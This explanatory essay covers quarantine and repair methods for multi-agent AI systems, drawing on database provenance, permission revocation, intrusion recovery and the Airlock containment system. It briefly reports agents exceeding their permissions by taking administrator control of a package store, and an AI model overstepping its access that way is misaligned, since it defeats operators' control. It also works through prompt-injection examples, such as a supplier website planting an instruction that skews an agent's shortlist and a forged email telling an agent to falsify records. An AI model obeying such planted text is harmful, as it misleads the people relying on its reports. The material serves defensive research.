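
Ideally, a system would mark each output with exactly the inputs it depends on. Cheney and colleagues prove that no general method can do this. A simplified version of the proof starts with any two queries and builds a third, which returns "true" when the two give the same result and "false" when they differ. If the third query returns "true" on one database, that answer needs a mark exactly when some change to the data would turn it to "false", which is possible only if the two original queries differ on some database. A method that always produced the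 minimal marks would therefore reveal whether any two queries always give the same result, and logicians have proved that no algorithm can do that for a query language this expressive. In simpler languages, an exact method can exist but take far too long to run.

Practical methods therefore err towards marking too much. The query "x minus x" always gives an empty set, but Cheney and colleagues' rules still mark the result with everything in x. They also mark the list of approved suppliers as a whole with every entry from the supplier list and every entry from the blocklist. These marks include every real dependency, so they can cause false quarantines but not missed descendants. Marking every output with every input would be just as safe, but it wouldn't help an operator decide what to quarantine.

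With a language model, safe marking comes close to that extreme. Any sentence in the model's context, the text it can see as it writes, might have changed the next word. Unless someone can rule out an influence, the safe course is to mark everything an agent writes with everything it has read, which is the same as setting a quarantine's scope by exposure. Cheney and colleagues also rely on queries having no side effects, which lets their rules safely drop an input that a query looked at but did not use. An agent, however, may have sent an email or changed a file along the way.

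### Withdrawing a permission

Permissions can form chains of descent just as facts do. In the 1970s, IBM's research database System R let the creator of a table grant other users the right to read or change it, and let them pass those rights on. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, held that revoking a grant should leave the system as if the grant had never been made. The system therefore also revokes every later grant that depended on it, directly or through other grants, unless that grant has independent support. According to a Purdue University lecture, *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, later databases kept the mechanism essentially unchanged.

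Timestamps determine which grants count as support. In one of Griffiths and Wade's examples, three users, here called Ann, Ben and Carol, each give Xavier some rights over a table of employees, and Xavier passes rights on to Yolanda.

| Time | Grant | Read | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Ann to Xavier | Yes | Yes | No |
| 20 | Ben to Xavier | Yes | No | Yes |
| 25 | Xavier to Yolanda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
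| 30 | Carol to Xavier | Yes | No | Yes |

At time 35, Ben revokes everything he gave Xavier. Yolanda keeps the rights to read and insert, because Ann had given Xavier both at time 15, before he passed them on. Yolanda loses the right to delete, because without Ben's grant Xavier would not have had that right when he passed it on at time 25. Xavier can still delete records himself, because Carol gave him that right at time 30.

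The timestamps are needed because grants can run in a circle. Suppose Ann grants Xavier a right, he grants it to Yolanda, and she grants it back to him. When Ann revokes her grant, Xavier still has one from Yolanda, and Yolanda has one from Xavier. Under a simpler rule that let users keep any right someone else had also granted them, both would keep the right even though nobody with proper authority still supports it. The timestamps prevent this, because Yolanda's grant to Xavier came after his grant to her and cannot have supported it.

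Even this careful rule can revoke too much if the records are incomplete. System R kept only the earliest of several identical grants from one user to another. Fagin's *On an Authorization Mechanism* (1978) showed that this could deny users rights they should still have. Suppose Xavier receives a right from Ann at time 10 and grants it to Yolanda at 20. He receives the same right from Ben at 25 and grants it to Yolanda again at 30. System R discards the second grant to Yolanda as a duplicate. If Ann then revokes her grant, System R also revokes the one from time 20, and Yolanda loses a right that the discarded grant would have preserved. Fagin corrected this by keeping every grant. Agent logs that merge repeated messages or handovers could cause false quarantines in the same way.

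Someone who grants a right may want it to end when they revoke it, even if other grants support it. Griffiths and Wade allow for this with labelled grants. If Ann labels her grant to Xavier and he passes the right to Yolanda under the same label, revoking Ann's grant also removes Yolanda's, even if Ben had separately given Xavier the same right. A company could use one label for all the permissions that agents pass along during a job, and withdraw them together if something goes wrong.

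Revocation removes permission for future actions but does not undo earlier ones. Griffiths and Wade do not try to stop an authorised user from copying data to people who should not see it. In their system, a user who has already passed the permission check keeps access until the current transaction ends, even if someone revokes it before then. Revocation cascades only through recorded grants. If there had been a record of which account created which, one revocation could have removed all the administrator accounts that OpenAI's agents made in July, but not the keys left in the store.

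### Revoking without the cascade

Cascading revocation can also remove people's access needlessly. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, describe an employee who changes jobs and no longer needs her old access. A cascading revocation would also remove the access she had granted to others, and someone would have to grant it all again. Bertino and colleagues propose a revocation that removes only her own access and records the person revoking it as the source of the grants she had made.

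This lets colleagues keep working but makes the record of who granted access inaccurate. If the manager who revoked her access later turns out to be compromised, the database will list him as the source of grants he never made. Bertino and colleagues suggest keeping a separate log of who really made each grant.

Bertino and colleagues also propose a negative authorisation, which blocks a user's rights without deleting them. It overrides any positive grant, and when someone lifts it, the old rights work again. Of all these mechanisms, it is the closest to a quarantine. It does not cascade, so an operator who also wants to block the user's grantees has to name them. Anyone who can pass on a right can also use a negative authorisation to deny it to anyone except the table's owner, so a hijacked agent with that power could quarantine healthy agents. Their remedy is to control the power to block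 separately from the power to grant.

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified ways of revoking access rights into eight schemes, based on three yes-or-no choices: whether a revocation spreads to people further down the chain, whether it overrides grants from others, and whether it blocks new grants. The right combination depends on the reason for revoking. Cramer and Casini point out in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* that it makes sense to keep the grants an employee has made when she moves to another post, but to delete them when she has abused her rights.

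Cramer and Casini also found cases in which the outcome depends on who happens to act first. Suppose Ann has given access directly to both Ben and Carol. Ben is about to give Carol the same access, and Ann is about to revoke Ben's in a way that spreads and overrides. Carol is unaffected if Ann acts first, but if Ben does, Carol also loses the access that Ann gave her directly. Such cases could arise often in an automatic quarantine of agents that exchange permissions every few seconds.

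### Why an agent is harder than a query

The case for keeping the Leeds record assumes that whoever read the contract read it correctly. That is safe to assume of a query, because a false record cannot change the query that reads it. But an injected instruction can change how an agent reads everything else. Suppose the forged email had also told the agent to record every customer's city as Leeds. The contract would still be genuine, but the agent's report of its contents would no longer be good evidence.

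The algebra can account for this if the agent gets its own letter. Let h be the agent that read the email. If h also read the table entry and the contract, the provenance of the Leeds record is a·b·h + c·h. Distrusting the agent sets h to 0, which removes the record even though the contract is sound. If a different agent, k, had read the contract without contact with the email or h, the provenance would be a·b·h + c·k, and the record would stay. A clean second source can therefore support a fact only if a clean agent read it. If no unexposed agent has read the contract yet, one can read it now, which takes much less work than repeating the whole job.

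Setting h to 0 treats exposure as contamination, which is often too harsh. If an agent that reads such an email has a 30% chance of obeying it, and the contract is certainly genuine, the Leeds record has a 30% chance of lacking sound support when h was its only reader.

A compromised agent's choices are harder to salvage than the facts it collected. For example, an agent might compare five suppliers, one of which has hidden an instruction on its website to leave out any company founded after 2010. The agent drops two competitors and reports accurate prices for the other three, copied from genuine price lists. Each price has clean where-provenance, and a clean agent could confirm it in seconds. But the shortlist depends on the injection, just as Cheney and colleagues' function depends on x, because the planted text determined which sources the agent used. A line-by-line check of the report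 would find no errors. An agent that has never seen the instruction has to redo the comparison to find the missing suppliers, which is a small case of repair by re-execution.

The rules for permissions do not carry over directly either. Under System R's rule, Xavier keeps any right for which he has independent support, which is reasonable if Ben has changed his mind about sharing. But if Xavier is a hijacked agent, a second valid token gives the attacker another way in, so the operator needs a block that overrides every grant. Yolanda is exposed if she has read notes that Xavier wrote, even if all her permissions trace back to Ann, whom nobody suspects. Tracing grants will not show this, so the operator also has to trace what she read.

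## Repairing a hacked computer without restoring everything

The simplest way to repair a hacked system is to restore a backup from before the attack. This removes the attacker's changes, but also everyone else's changes since the backup. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) points out that an owner can take days or weeks to discover a break-in, so a lot of work may be lost. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to undo an attack and its consequences while keeping everything else.

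### Undoing transactions

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database carries out as a unit, such as a transfer between two accounts. If an attacker inserts a false transaction, any later transaction that reads its results may also write bad values. *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* (Liu and Jajodia, 2001) gives a short example with five transactions, listed below in the order they finished, with new labels. Each transaction read every record it changed.

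| Transaction | Records read and changed |
|---|---|
| 1 (the attack) | A, B |
| 2 | E |
| 3 | A, C |
| 4 | C, D |
| 5 | B, C, E |

Transaction 3 read A after the attack, so the value it wrote to C is suspect. Transaction 4 read C and passed the damage to D, and transaction 5 read B and C and passed the damage to E. By the end, all five records are damaged, although transaction 2 was legitimate and read no damaged data.

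To repair the database, the system gives each record its latest undamaged value. For A, B, C and D, that is the value from before the attack. For E, it is the value that transaction 2 wrote, which an older backup would not contain. Transactions 3, 4 and 5 were also legitimate, but the repair erases their changes, so users would have to submit them again.

Liu and Jajodia adapted this method from earlier work with Paul Ammann. It needs a record of what each transaction read, which commercial databases usually don't keep because they log only writes. A log that lists an agent's actions but not what it read would have the same gap.

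### Lock first, release later

The database keeps running during the repair. In one-phase confinement, the system locks a record only once it has established that the record is damaged, which requires working through the log from the attack onwards. In the meantime, new transactions can read damaged records and spread the damage, giving the system more to check. If the damage spreads faster than the system can repair it, the repair may never finish.

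Liu and Jajodia's multi-phase method locks every record that might be damaged before investigating which ones are. As soon as a detector identifies the false transaction, the system locks everything that transaction wrote and every record that has changed since it finished. It doesn't need to know which transactions read which records, because each record carries the time of its last change. It also cancels any unfinished transaction that has already read a locked record. The damage then can't spread, and the system can release records as it finds them to be clean. OpenAI's broad hold in July 2026 was similar in that it could also start before anyone had traced the lineage.

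Liu and Jajodia's system releases a record only if a clean transaction was the last to change it. In the example, the system soon finds that transaction 2 is clean, but E must stay blocked because transaction 5 damaged it later. Similarly, an agent whose morning work looks clean may have read a planted instruction in the afternoon.

The disadvantage is that people can't use the locked records. Liu and Jajodia expect only a small portion of them to be damaged in most cases, so most of the locks are false quarantines. To shorten the wait, they add faster checks based on what each type of transaction can read and write. In a standard test database for a wholesale supplier, for example, a false delivery transaction cannot affect the transactions that enter new orders. The system can work this out in advance and release some records without reading the detailed log. It then runs a slower check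 on the particular accounts involved, and reads the full log to decide which of the remaining records to release.

In *DDCS* (2003), Liu and Wang describe a prototype that starts all these checks at once and lets them run at different speeds. If a second, earlier attack is discovered during the repair, the prototype moves the start of the locked period back, locks the released records again and restarts the checks from the earlier point. OpenAI's responders would have needed something similar, since they kept finding that the trouble had started earlier than they thought.

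Neither paper measures how much legitimate work the locks delayed. Liu and Jajodia report only that the software for intercepting transactions added 10% to 30% to response times in a preliminary test on simulated data. The older alternative is to roll back the whole database and rerun every honest transaction. Rhujittawiwat, Ravan and colleagues (2021) consider this inefficient, partly because nobody can use the database until the process finishes.

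An owner who can't accept long locks can lock fewer records and tolerate some spread. Liu and Jajodia suggest estimating the chance of damage from past attacks. Suppose 6 of the last 10 attacks damaged records changed in a certain period after the attack, and those 6 damaged 20% of such records on average. The chance that a record changed in that period is damaged is then 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, and the system locks these records only if this exceeds a chosen threshold. The break-even rule sets that threshold at C/H. Some damage will escape the locks, so the system has to keep checking new transactions.

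### Tracing an attack through a computer

Most activity on a computer is not divided into transactions, but the operating system can still log when one program starts another and when a program reads or writes a file. BackTracker, a tool from 2003, uses such a log to work backwards from a symptom, such as a suspicious file. It finds the program that wrote the file, then whatever started that program or supplied it with data beforehand, and so on until it reaches the attacker's point of entry.

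In one real break-in, on a computer set up to attract attackers, the day's log contained about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program reduced these to 9,825, and filters reduced them to 28. The filters ignore certain files that many programs use, such as the history of typed commands. Ignoring these files makes the result readable, but it could hide a step if the attacker used one of them.

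Tracing backwards can identify the compromised ancestor, but a quarantine also requires finding its descendants. *The Taser Intrusion Recovery System* (Goel, Po and colleagues, 2005) describes a system that traces an attack back to its source and then forward to what the source affected. Taser marks the source as tainted and spreads the taint to every file that a tainted program writes, every program that reads a tainted file, and every program that a tainted program starts. It then undoes the tainted changes.

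If applied strictly, this rule can taint almost everything. In one test, an attacker added an account to the password file. Every later login read that file, so Taser would have undone all the work users did after that. Goel and colleagues reduced the problem with looser policies, which ignore some kinds of reading, and with a whitelist of files that cannot pass taint on.

The researchers tested Taser for about a week on a computer running a photo-sharing website with simulated visitors. They staged six incidents, including break-ins and administrators' mistakes, and worked out by hand which changes Taser should undo. The table gives the results of repairs made a week after each incident. The strict policy follows nearly every connection. The loose policy ignores what programs read from files, but still counts running a tainted program as a connection.

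| Incident | Changes to undo | Legitimate changes lost by restoring a snapshot | Legitimate changes lost under the strict policy | Bad changes missed under the loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden store of illegal pictures | 507 | 4,154 | 7 | 2 |
| Deleted source code | 739 | 5,338 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered student grades | 167 | 4,617 | 4 | 1 |
| Tampered database | 3 | 2,557 | 0 | 2 |
| Software installed in the wrong place | 350 | 5,006 | 1 | 0 |
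| Guest account with a weak password | 39 | 4,982 | 11 | 0 |

The strict policy missed no bad changes and the loose policy undid no legitimate ones. Both did far better than restoring a snapshot.

However, the strict policy's results depend on a white list that Goel and colleagues adjusted after seeing what went wrong. They added the password files for the first incident and the photo site's index files for the last. An operator facing a new attack would not know in advance which files to add. The white list also caused a policy between the strict and loose ones to miss part of the first attack. The attacker logged in again two days later and saved two more pictures, which that policy would have caught if the password files had not been on the list.

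The counts also leave out some lost work. In the database incident, Taser restored the damaged files to their state just before the attacker deleted records, but it could not recover the legitimate entries people made afterwards. The table still shows no legitimate changes lost under the strict policy. Taser treats each file's contents as a single object, so it cannot separate good entries from bad ones, which Liu and Jajodia's method can do.

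Taser has a sensible way of handling legitimate work that depends on a bad change. In the software incident, an administrator saved a PDF reader in a folder that the misplaced installation had created. The strict policy removed the PDF reader. The looser policies kept the reader and the folder, but added a label to the folder's name to show that the folder should not have existed. An operator could likewise keep a useful report from a suspect agent but label it until someone has checked it.

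Goel and colleagues found that it worked best to run several policies and compare them. Changes that every policy would undo are probably bad, and a person needs to judge only the changes the policies disagree on. This would work for agents too. An operator could apply a narrow rule and a wide one, and spend limited inspection time on the agents that only the wide rule selects.

### Dependency explosion

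In Taser's last incident, someone guessed a guest's password and uploaded 14 pictures to the photo site. Each of the server's worker processes handles many visitors in turn. If a worker stays tainted after handling the attacker's visit, everything it does for later visitors becomes tainted too. Security researchers call this dependency explosion, because a long-running process appears to connect every input to every later output.

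Taser normally avoids this by dividing a worker's life into intervals, starting a new one whenever the worker reads from a different outside connection. Goel and colleagues measured the benefit by repeating the analysis without the divisions. The repair after a week then lost 701 legitimate changes instead of 11 under the strict policy, and 126 instead of 0 under the loose one. The losses would have been larger if the server had not regularly replaced its workers.

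The divisions are reasonable for a web server, which usually carries little over from one visitor to the next. But if an attacker had altered the worker's own memory, the change could have affected the next visitor, and Taser would have missed the connection.

The assumption usually fails for an agent, because earlier text stays in the model's context while it works on the next task. Suppose an agent answers 200 support tickets in one long conversation and ticket 40 contains an injection. All 161 answers from ticket 40 onward are exposed. If the agent had started each ticket with an empty context and no shared notes, only one answer would be exposed. Developers can make a future quarantine much smaller by clearing an agent's context between tasks, if the log shows when they did so and what the agent carried over.

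### Re-running only what changed

Kim and colleagues took a different approach with Retro, which identifies what an attack changed by rerunning the affected programs without the attack. In their example, an attacker named Eve adds an account for herself to a computer's password file and alters a program that people use to make PDFs so that it restarts her malicious software.

Once an administrator has identified Eve's break-in, Retro restores the files she changed and replaces her action with one that does nothing. It then checks each later action that used those files. Alice's later login read the altered password file but used only her own entry, which Eve had not changed, so Retro keeps the login and everything that followed from it. Taser's strict rule would have marked all of it as tainted. The altered PDF program did affect the people who used it, so Retro runs their commands again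 with the original version. If a command then behaves as it did before, Retro can leave later work alone.

This avoids the limit that Cheney and colleagues proved for dependency provenance, which has to account for every way an input could change. Retro has to account for only one change, the removal of the attack, and it can make that change to determine its effects.

Kim and colleagues tested Retro on ten attacks: two real ones, two they designed to be difficult, and six from earlier research. Six of the repairs needed no help from the user. In two others, the user had to confirm that a login session belonged to the attacker, and in the last two, the user had to redo some work by hand. Retro repaired all the attacks from the Taser paper without losing legitimate changes or leaving malicious ones in place, and needed no white list.

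Retro's logging slows the computer and takes up a lot of disk space. On a website for submitting conference papers, under the load of the last half-hour before a deadline, it slowed the system by 35% and produced 4 GB of logs a day. Dedicating a processor core to Retro removed this slowdown. Under extreme workloads, such as compiling the Linux kernel over and over, the slowdown was 89% to 127% and the logs grew by 100 to 150 GB a day. Retro deletes old logs when it runs out of space, and it cannot directly undo a break-in whose logs are gone. It also assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the logs or the core of the operating system.

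### When the program is a language model

Retro works best when a program always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's output is usually partly random, so an agent may write a different report or choose a different plan when it is rerun on the same input.

Part of Retro's method still works. If an agent never received the planted text or anything derived from it, the operator can keep its original output without running it again. The method has problems with agents that do have to run again. Suppose a contaminated agent wrote a report that 100 others read, and the injection made no difference to its content. The new report will still be worded differently, so a repair that relies on a simple comparison would treat it as changed and rerun all 100 readers, then every agent that had read their work, and so on through the whole family.

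It would help to compare the agents' decisions rather than their wording. If both versions of the report recommend the same supplier at the same price, most readers can probably keep their work. If decisions also vary from run to run, the operator could run the agent several times. Suppose an agent approved a refund after reading a poisoned email, and the operator runs it 20 times without the email. If it approves the refund 19 times, the email probably made little difference, but if it approves only once, the email was probably responsible. Ten approvals would be inconclusive, and the operator would have to go back to weighing the harm against the cost. This test takes 20 runs to judge one decision, so it makes sense only for important ones.

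Taser is less sensitive to randomness because it reapplies the legitimate changes from its log instead of running programs again. An operator could likewise reapply the file edits of clean agents exactly as the agents first made them. This preserves good work, but it can't show what a contaminated agent would have done without the attack.

Tracing backwards and locking first also work for agents, since neither requires a second run. Liu and Jajodia's fastest release check cannot be applied directly, because it depends on knowing in advance what a program can read, and an agent chooses what to read as it runs. The operator can use permissions instead. If an agent had no access to the folder with the poisoned file, it cannot have read the file there. The operator can rule out that route without reading the agent's transcript, although the agent could still have received the text from another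 agent. Relying on permissions is safe only if the agent could not get around them, as OpenAI's agents did when they took administrator control of the package store.

### What a repair cannot take back

These methods restore the state of a system that the operator controls. For effects outside that system, Retro uses compensating actions where it can. For example, if a repair changes what a user should have seen on screen, Retro sends the user the differences between the old and new versions. Where it has no suitable action, it pauses so that the administrator can decide what to do. Kim, Chandra and Zeldovich (2012) built an early prototype, DARE, that extends the approach to attacks that spread between machines. This could help a company whose own servers have infected one another, but it couldn't repair servers that belong to someone else.

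Agents make this problem worse because people often use them to act on the outside world. Rerunning an agent can add to the damage. An agent that pays invoices, for example, might pay them all a second time. The operator therefore has to disconnect its outgoing tools and give it the recorded replies from the first run. If the agent makes a request it didn't make the first time, there is no recorded reply, and a person has to step in. Afterwards, the operator can compare the actions from the two runs and correct the differences, such as by cancelling an order or sending an apology. The operator also has to replace any leaked passwords, but cannot make leaked medical records secret again.

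The more harm an operator can repair, the fewer agents it needs to isolate. In the earlier illustration of the break-even rule, with H at 100 and C at 1, the operator isolated 155 agents. Suppose those agents only edit internal files, and good logs let the operator undo 90% of the harm later with little effort. The remaining harm is 10, so the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. Second-generation agents have a 9% chance of contamination, just below the new threshold. If we again leave out onward spread, the operator needs to isolate only the five first-generation agents. If the same agents can send emails or make payments, most of the harm may be impossible to repair, and the operator would again have reason to isolate all 155.

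## Airlock: stopping only what the bad data reached

When harm can't be repaired, the operator has to stop contaminated agents before they act. Airlock, which Zhan and colleagues described in November 2026, tries to do this without stopping healthy agents. It starts from an alert that names a faulty output, works out which tasks that output has reached, and blocks the actions those tasks could take next. Its tests also measured how much healthy work different kinds of containment destroy.

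### Who gave permission and who read what

Airlock runs on EdgeCitadel, a system for running agents across several computers. *EdgeCitadel* (Zhan, Zhang and Haddadi, 2026) described an earlier version with a recorder that watched the agents' messages without handling them. The recorder could crash without interrupting the agents, but it couldn't stop a message. In Airlock's version, each computer, called a site, runs a supervising program. Agents have to go through this program to start other agents, exchange data or control a device, and they never hold the device passwords.

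The supervising programs enforce a tree of permissions. A subagent gets a permission only if its parent has it and the administrator allows it for that subagent. For example, a parent that can read the calendar and switch on lamps can start a subagent that only reads the calendar, but not one that opens doors.

An agent can read a file written by an agent in a different branch of this tree, so the supervising programs also log what each task reads and writes. A central controller combines their logs into a provenance graph. A task or file is tainted if it is the origin named in the alert, or if it used something that was already tainted at the time.

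The timing rule prevents many false quarantines. Suppose a research agent writes a summary at 10:00, reads a poisoned web page at 10:05 and writes a second summary at 10:10. An editor that read only the first summary stays untainted. A graph linking agents that had communicated, regardless of when, would have included that editor.

In Airlock, taint passes only through data and shared conversations. The graph also records which agent started which, but a subagent does not become tainted just because a tainted agent started it. A tainted task was exposed to bad data but may not have been affected by it, because Airlock assumes that a task used everything it received unless the task declares which inputs it used. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, three pieces of writing based on an out-of-date copy tainted 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board.

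### Full quarantine

Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses every tainted task, removes the task's permission to send anything out, and holds the files the task has written and the actions it has scheduled. It also pauses any task that becomes tainted later.

Pausing the tasks would not be enough. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a task can leave behind queued jobs, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials that still work after its process has stopped. For example, if an agent schedules a payment for midnight and finishes at noon, there is no process left to pause.

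### Finding the cheapest cut

The alternative is the optimized cut, which lets tainted agents continue as long as they can't cause a protected action. The operator decides in advance which actions to protect. The controller then draws a graph of the work in progress, showing every route by which tainted work could lead to a protected action. It looks for the set of blocks that closes all of these routes with the smallest estimated loss of healthy work.

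For example, suppose a purchasing assistant has read a price list with a false entry. It answers staff questions and pays invoices, and it has a message on its way to a buying agent, which places orders. Payments and orders are protected, but answers to staff are not. The controller has four possible blocks, with invented costs:

| Block | What it stops | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the assistant | Its answers, its payments and the message | 6 |
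| Revoke the assistant's permission to pay | Its payments | 1 |
| Hold the message | The message | 2 |
| Revoke the buying agent's permission to order | All its orders | 4 |

Two routes need closing. The assistant can make a payment itself, or its message can lead the buying agent to place a bad order. Pausing the assistant closes both routes at a cost of 6, and revoking both agents' permissions closes them at a cost of 5. The lowest-cost cut, at 3, holds the message and revokes the assistant's permission to pay, so the assistant can keep answering questions.

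Now suppose the message will arrive in 0.3 seconds. By default, Airlock allows 0.4 seconds for a command to take effect and 0.05 seconds for planning, so it relies on a block only if

current time + 0.05 + 0.4 < time of the event to be blocked.

Airlock can't count on holding the message, and pausing the assistant would also be too late to stop the message. The buying agent won't place its next order for five seconds, so Airlock has time to revoke its permission to order. The lowest-cost cut that will work is now the one with a cost of 5.

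Deadlines made little difference in the tests. When Zhan and colleagues delayed Airlock's commands by four seconds, a version that ignored deadlines let a tainted action through in one of 12 runs, and the standard version let none through.

With many agents, comparing every combination of blocks would take too long, and no known method solves every version of this problem quickly. Airlock usually avoids the difficulty because the blocks on any one agent nest inside one another, so pausing an agent stops everything that revoking one of its permissions would stop. When blocks nest, a standard network calculation finds the exact least disruptive combination in about 0.03 milliseconds. A credential shared by several agents can break the nesting, since revoking it affects all of them at once, and the controller may then need slower methods.

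### Why Airlock blocks first and releases later

A cut is correct only for the graph that the controller used to compute it. Meanwhile the agents keep working, and logs from different sites arrive at different speeds. The controller might know that the assistant has written a tainted file, but not yet have the log showing that a delivery agent on another computer has read it. A cut around the assistant alone would leave the delivery agent free to act. Airlock therefore takes three steps:

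1. **Fence.** The controller immediately applies the best cut it can find. It also labels all the work that tainted data could still reach, so that new messages and actions from this work wait for a check. If a protected action is imminent, it temporarily blocks everything leaving the tainted work.
2. **Catch up.** Each site confirms its blocks and marks the point its log had reached when they took effect. The controller reads every log up to that point, updates the taint and checks that no route to a protected action remains.
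3. **Prune.** The controller computes the cheapest cut again from the updated graph and adds any new blocks. Only then does it release the temporary holds it no longer needs, and only if every route stays closed without them.

If a log is missing, the controller releases nothing. Zhan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no tainted work can cause a protected action once the second step is complete. Before that, some tainted actions may still get through. In the main tests, Airlock reached this point in a median of 0.18 seconds, and within 0.55 seconds in 90% of runs. The labels were essential, since tainted actions got through in 31 of 400 runs when the researchers left some labels out of a simplified model of the system.

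Liu and Jajodia's database method also locks first and investigates afterwards, but it locks every record changed since the attack. Airlock locks less because its graph already shows much of where the bad data went.

### Cancelling one agent or all of them

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with the controls in two widely used systems, Agent2Agent (A2A) and LangGraph. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes A2A as an open standard for communication between agents, possibly from different companies. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a command that cancels one task in progress. LangChain's LangGraph can cancel a whole run or return it to an earlier checkpoint.

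The tests used workflows with seven agents at three sites. Simple programs played the agents, so every method was tested on the same plan and planted fault. A run counted as clean if no tainted work caused a protected action between the alert and the end of the run. The tests also measured how much of the healthy work at risk survived without having to be redone.

| Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept (median) |
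|---|---|---|
| A2A, block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, roll back and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent failed in 30 runs because other agents had already read its output. It failed again in all ten further runs, where tainted agents also took unplanned actions and started new tasks.

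LangGraph's rollback eventually finished nearly all the healthy work, but it had to rerun 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions. This happened because everything after the checkpoint runs again, including requests to other systems, as LangChain's *Use time travel* explains.

These gaps extend beyond A2A and LangGraph. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the controls in seven agent frameworks and protocols and found none that identifies which agents have used a faulty output.

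### Blocking only the source

Several research systems also concentrate on the agent that caused the problem. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to spot compromised agents from their messages, then cuts those agents' outgoing links. In a test with 65 agents, 51% gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds of discussion without the defence, compared with 12% with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time the system identifies an attacker.

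Zhan and colleagues tested each method in 54 runs. Cutting only the faulty agent's links, as G-Safeguard does, gave 12 clean runs. Stopping the faulty agent's whole team, an approach based on *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025), gave 15. Blocking only the faulty output, modelled on the message filter that *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes, gave 3. With each of the two forms of Airlock, all 54 runs were clean.

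This comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier systems. Each method received one alert about the original fault, whereas the real G-Safeguard checks every agent again after each round and could catch some agents contaminated later. The results show that isolating only the source is too narrow once other agents have read its output, but they don't show how well the complete earlier systems would have done.

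An early enough alert reverses the result. In another test, a planner gave a home assistant a schedule that named the wrong device. The assistant answered questions and controlled a lamp, while a separate automation agent ran two other devices without using the schedule. The test compared an early alert, which came before the assistant had read the schedule, with a late one, which came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. The table gives averages over five runs, with the early alert's result first.

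| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Healthy automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 0 / 33 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the planner's links | 17 / 11 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the whole team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block every device | 0 / 0 | 45 / 33 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
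| Full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Optimized cut | 0 / 0 | 35.6 / 32.6 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

With the early alert, blocking the schedule was best. It stopped every wrong command and kept all 45 answers correct, whereas each form of Airlock blocked the schedule in time in only one run out of five. With the late alert, blocking the schedule achieved nothing. By then, in a typical uncontained run, 15 of the 81 tasks were already tainted and seven wrong lamp commands had gone out. The next wrong command came 7.6 seconds after the alert, which left time to prevent further harm, but only by acting on the assistant as well as the planner.

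### What it cost to stop healthy agents

The 54-run test is also the best evidence of how much healthy work is lost to false quarantines. All three methods it compared let no tainted actions through. Stopping every task that the workflow plan placed downstream of the fault kept a median of only 38% of the healthy work. Blocking all protected types of action, whoever attempted them, kept 65%, and full quarantine kept 83%. Knowing which tasks had actually read the bad data, rather than which ones might have, reduced the median loss from 62% to 17%.

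The optimized cut kept a median of 100% of the work, but its advantage over full quarantine is much less certain than the medians suggest. When Zhan and colleagues compared the two on matching runs from the A2A test, the cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did better on some workflows and worse on others, keeping 51.5 points more than full quarantine in one case and 30.9 points less in another.

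The cut clearly did better than full quarantine when contamination spread very quickly. In ten runs of one workflow where every tainted task also took unplanned actions and started more tasks, the cut kept 100% of the healthy work and full quarantine kept 54%. Both left no contamination in any run. When contamination spread more slowly, the two kept about the same amount of healthy work.

That result may not apply to other workflows. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spreading contamination, the cut was clean slightly more often than full quarantine but kept 0.76 points less work. The exact calculation may also be unnecessary, since a simpler method that repeatedly chose the block with the best value did as well in the 54-run test, although nobody tried it under the fastest spread.

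Full quarantine is therefore a sensible default. It needs no list of protected actions and used about half as many control messages. The cut is worth its extra complexity when tainted agents do a lot of valuable work that can't cause serious harm.

Better estimates of C, the work lost to isolation, would make the cut more useful. Airlock estimated the loss from removing an agent's permission mainly from the healthy work the agent was doing at that moment, so it predicted almost no loss from blocking an idle agent with ten tasks planned for the afternoon. Across the test runs, these estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with the work actually lost. Recalculating them from the work each agent was still expected to do raised the correlation to 0.7.

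### Tests with language models and real lamps

Zhan and colleagues also ran 161 tests in which language models controlled real lamps. They used local models, cloud models including Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a mixture of the two. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar, and an assistant answered questions about the day's schedule. In most runs, the researchers planted a false booking.

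Every agent that read the false booking used it, so the transmission rate for an ordinary-looking false fact may be close to 1. If so, quarantining every agent exposed to such a fact will stop few uncontaminated ones. An injected instruction may spread less reliably, because a model can recognise it and refuse to follow it.

Without containment, agents took 135 wrong protected actions after the alerts, either switching lamps or posting room announcements. With either form of Airlock, they took none. The researchers checked this against an independent record of the lamps. All 1,870 recorded changes matched a command that Airlock had allowed, and none of the 704 lamp commands it held took effect.

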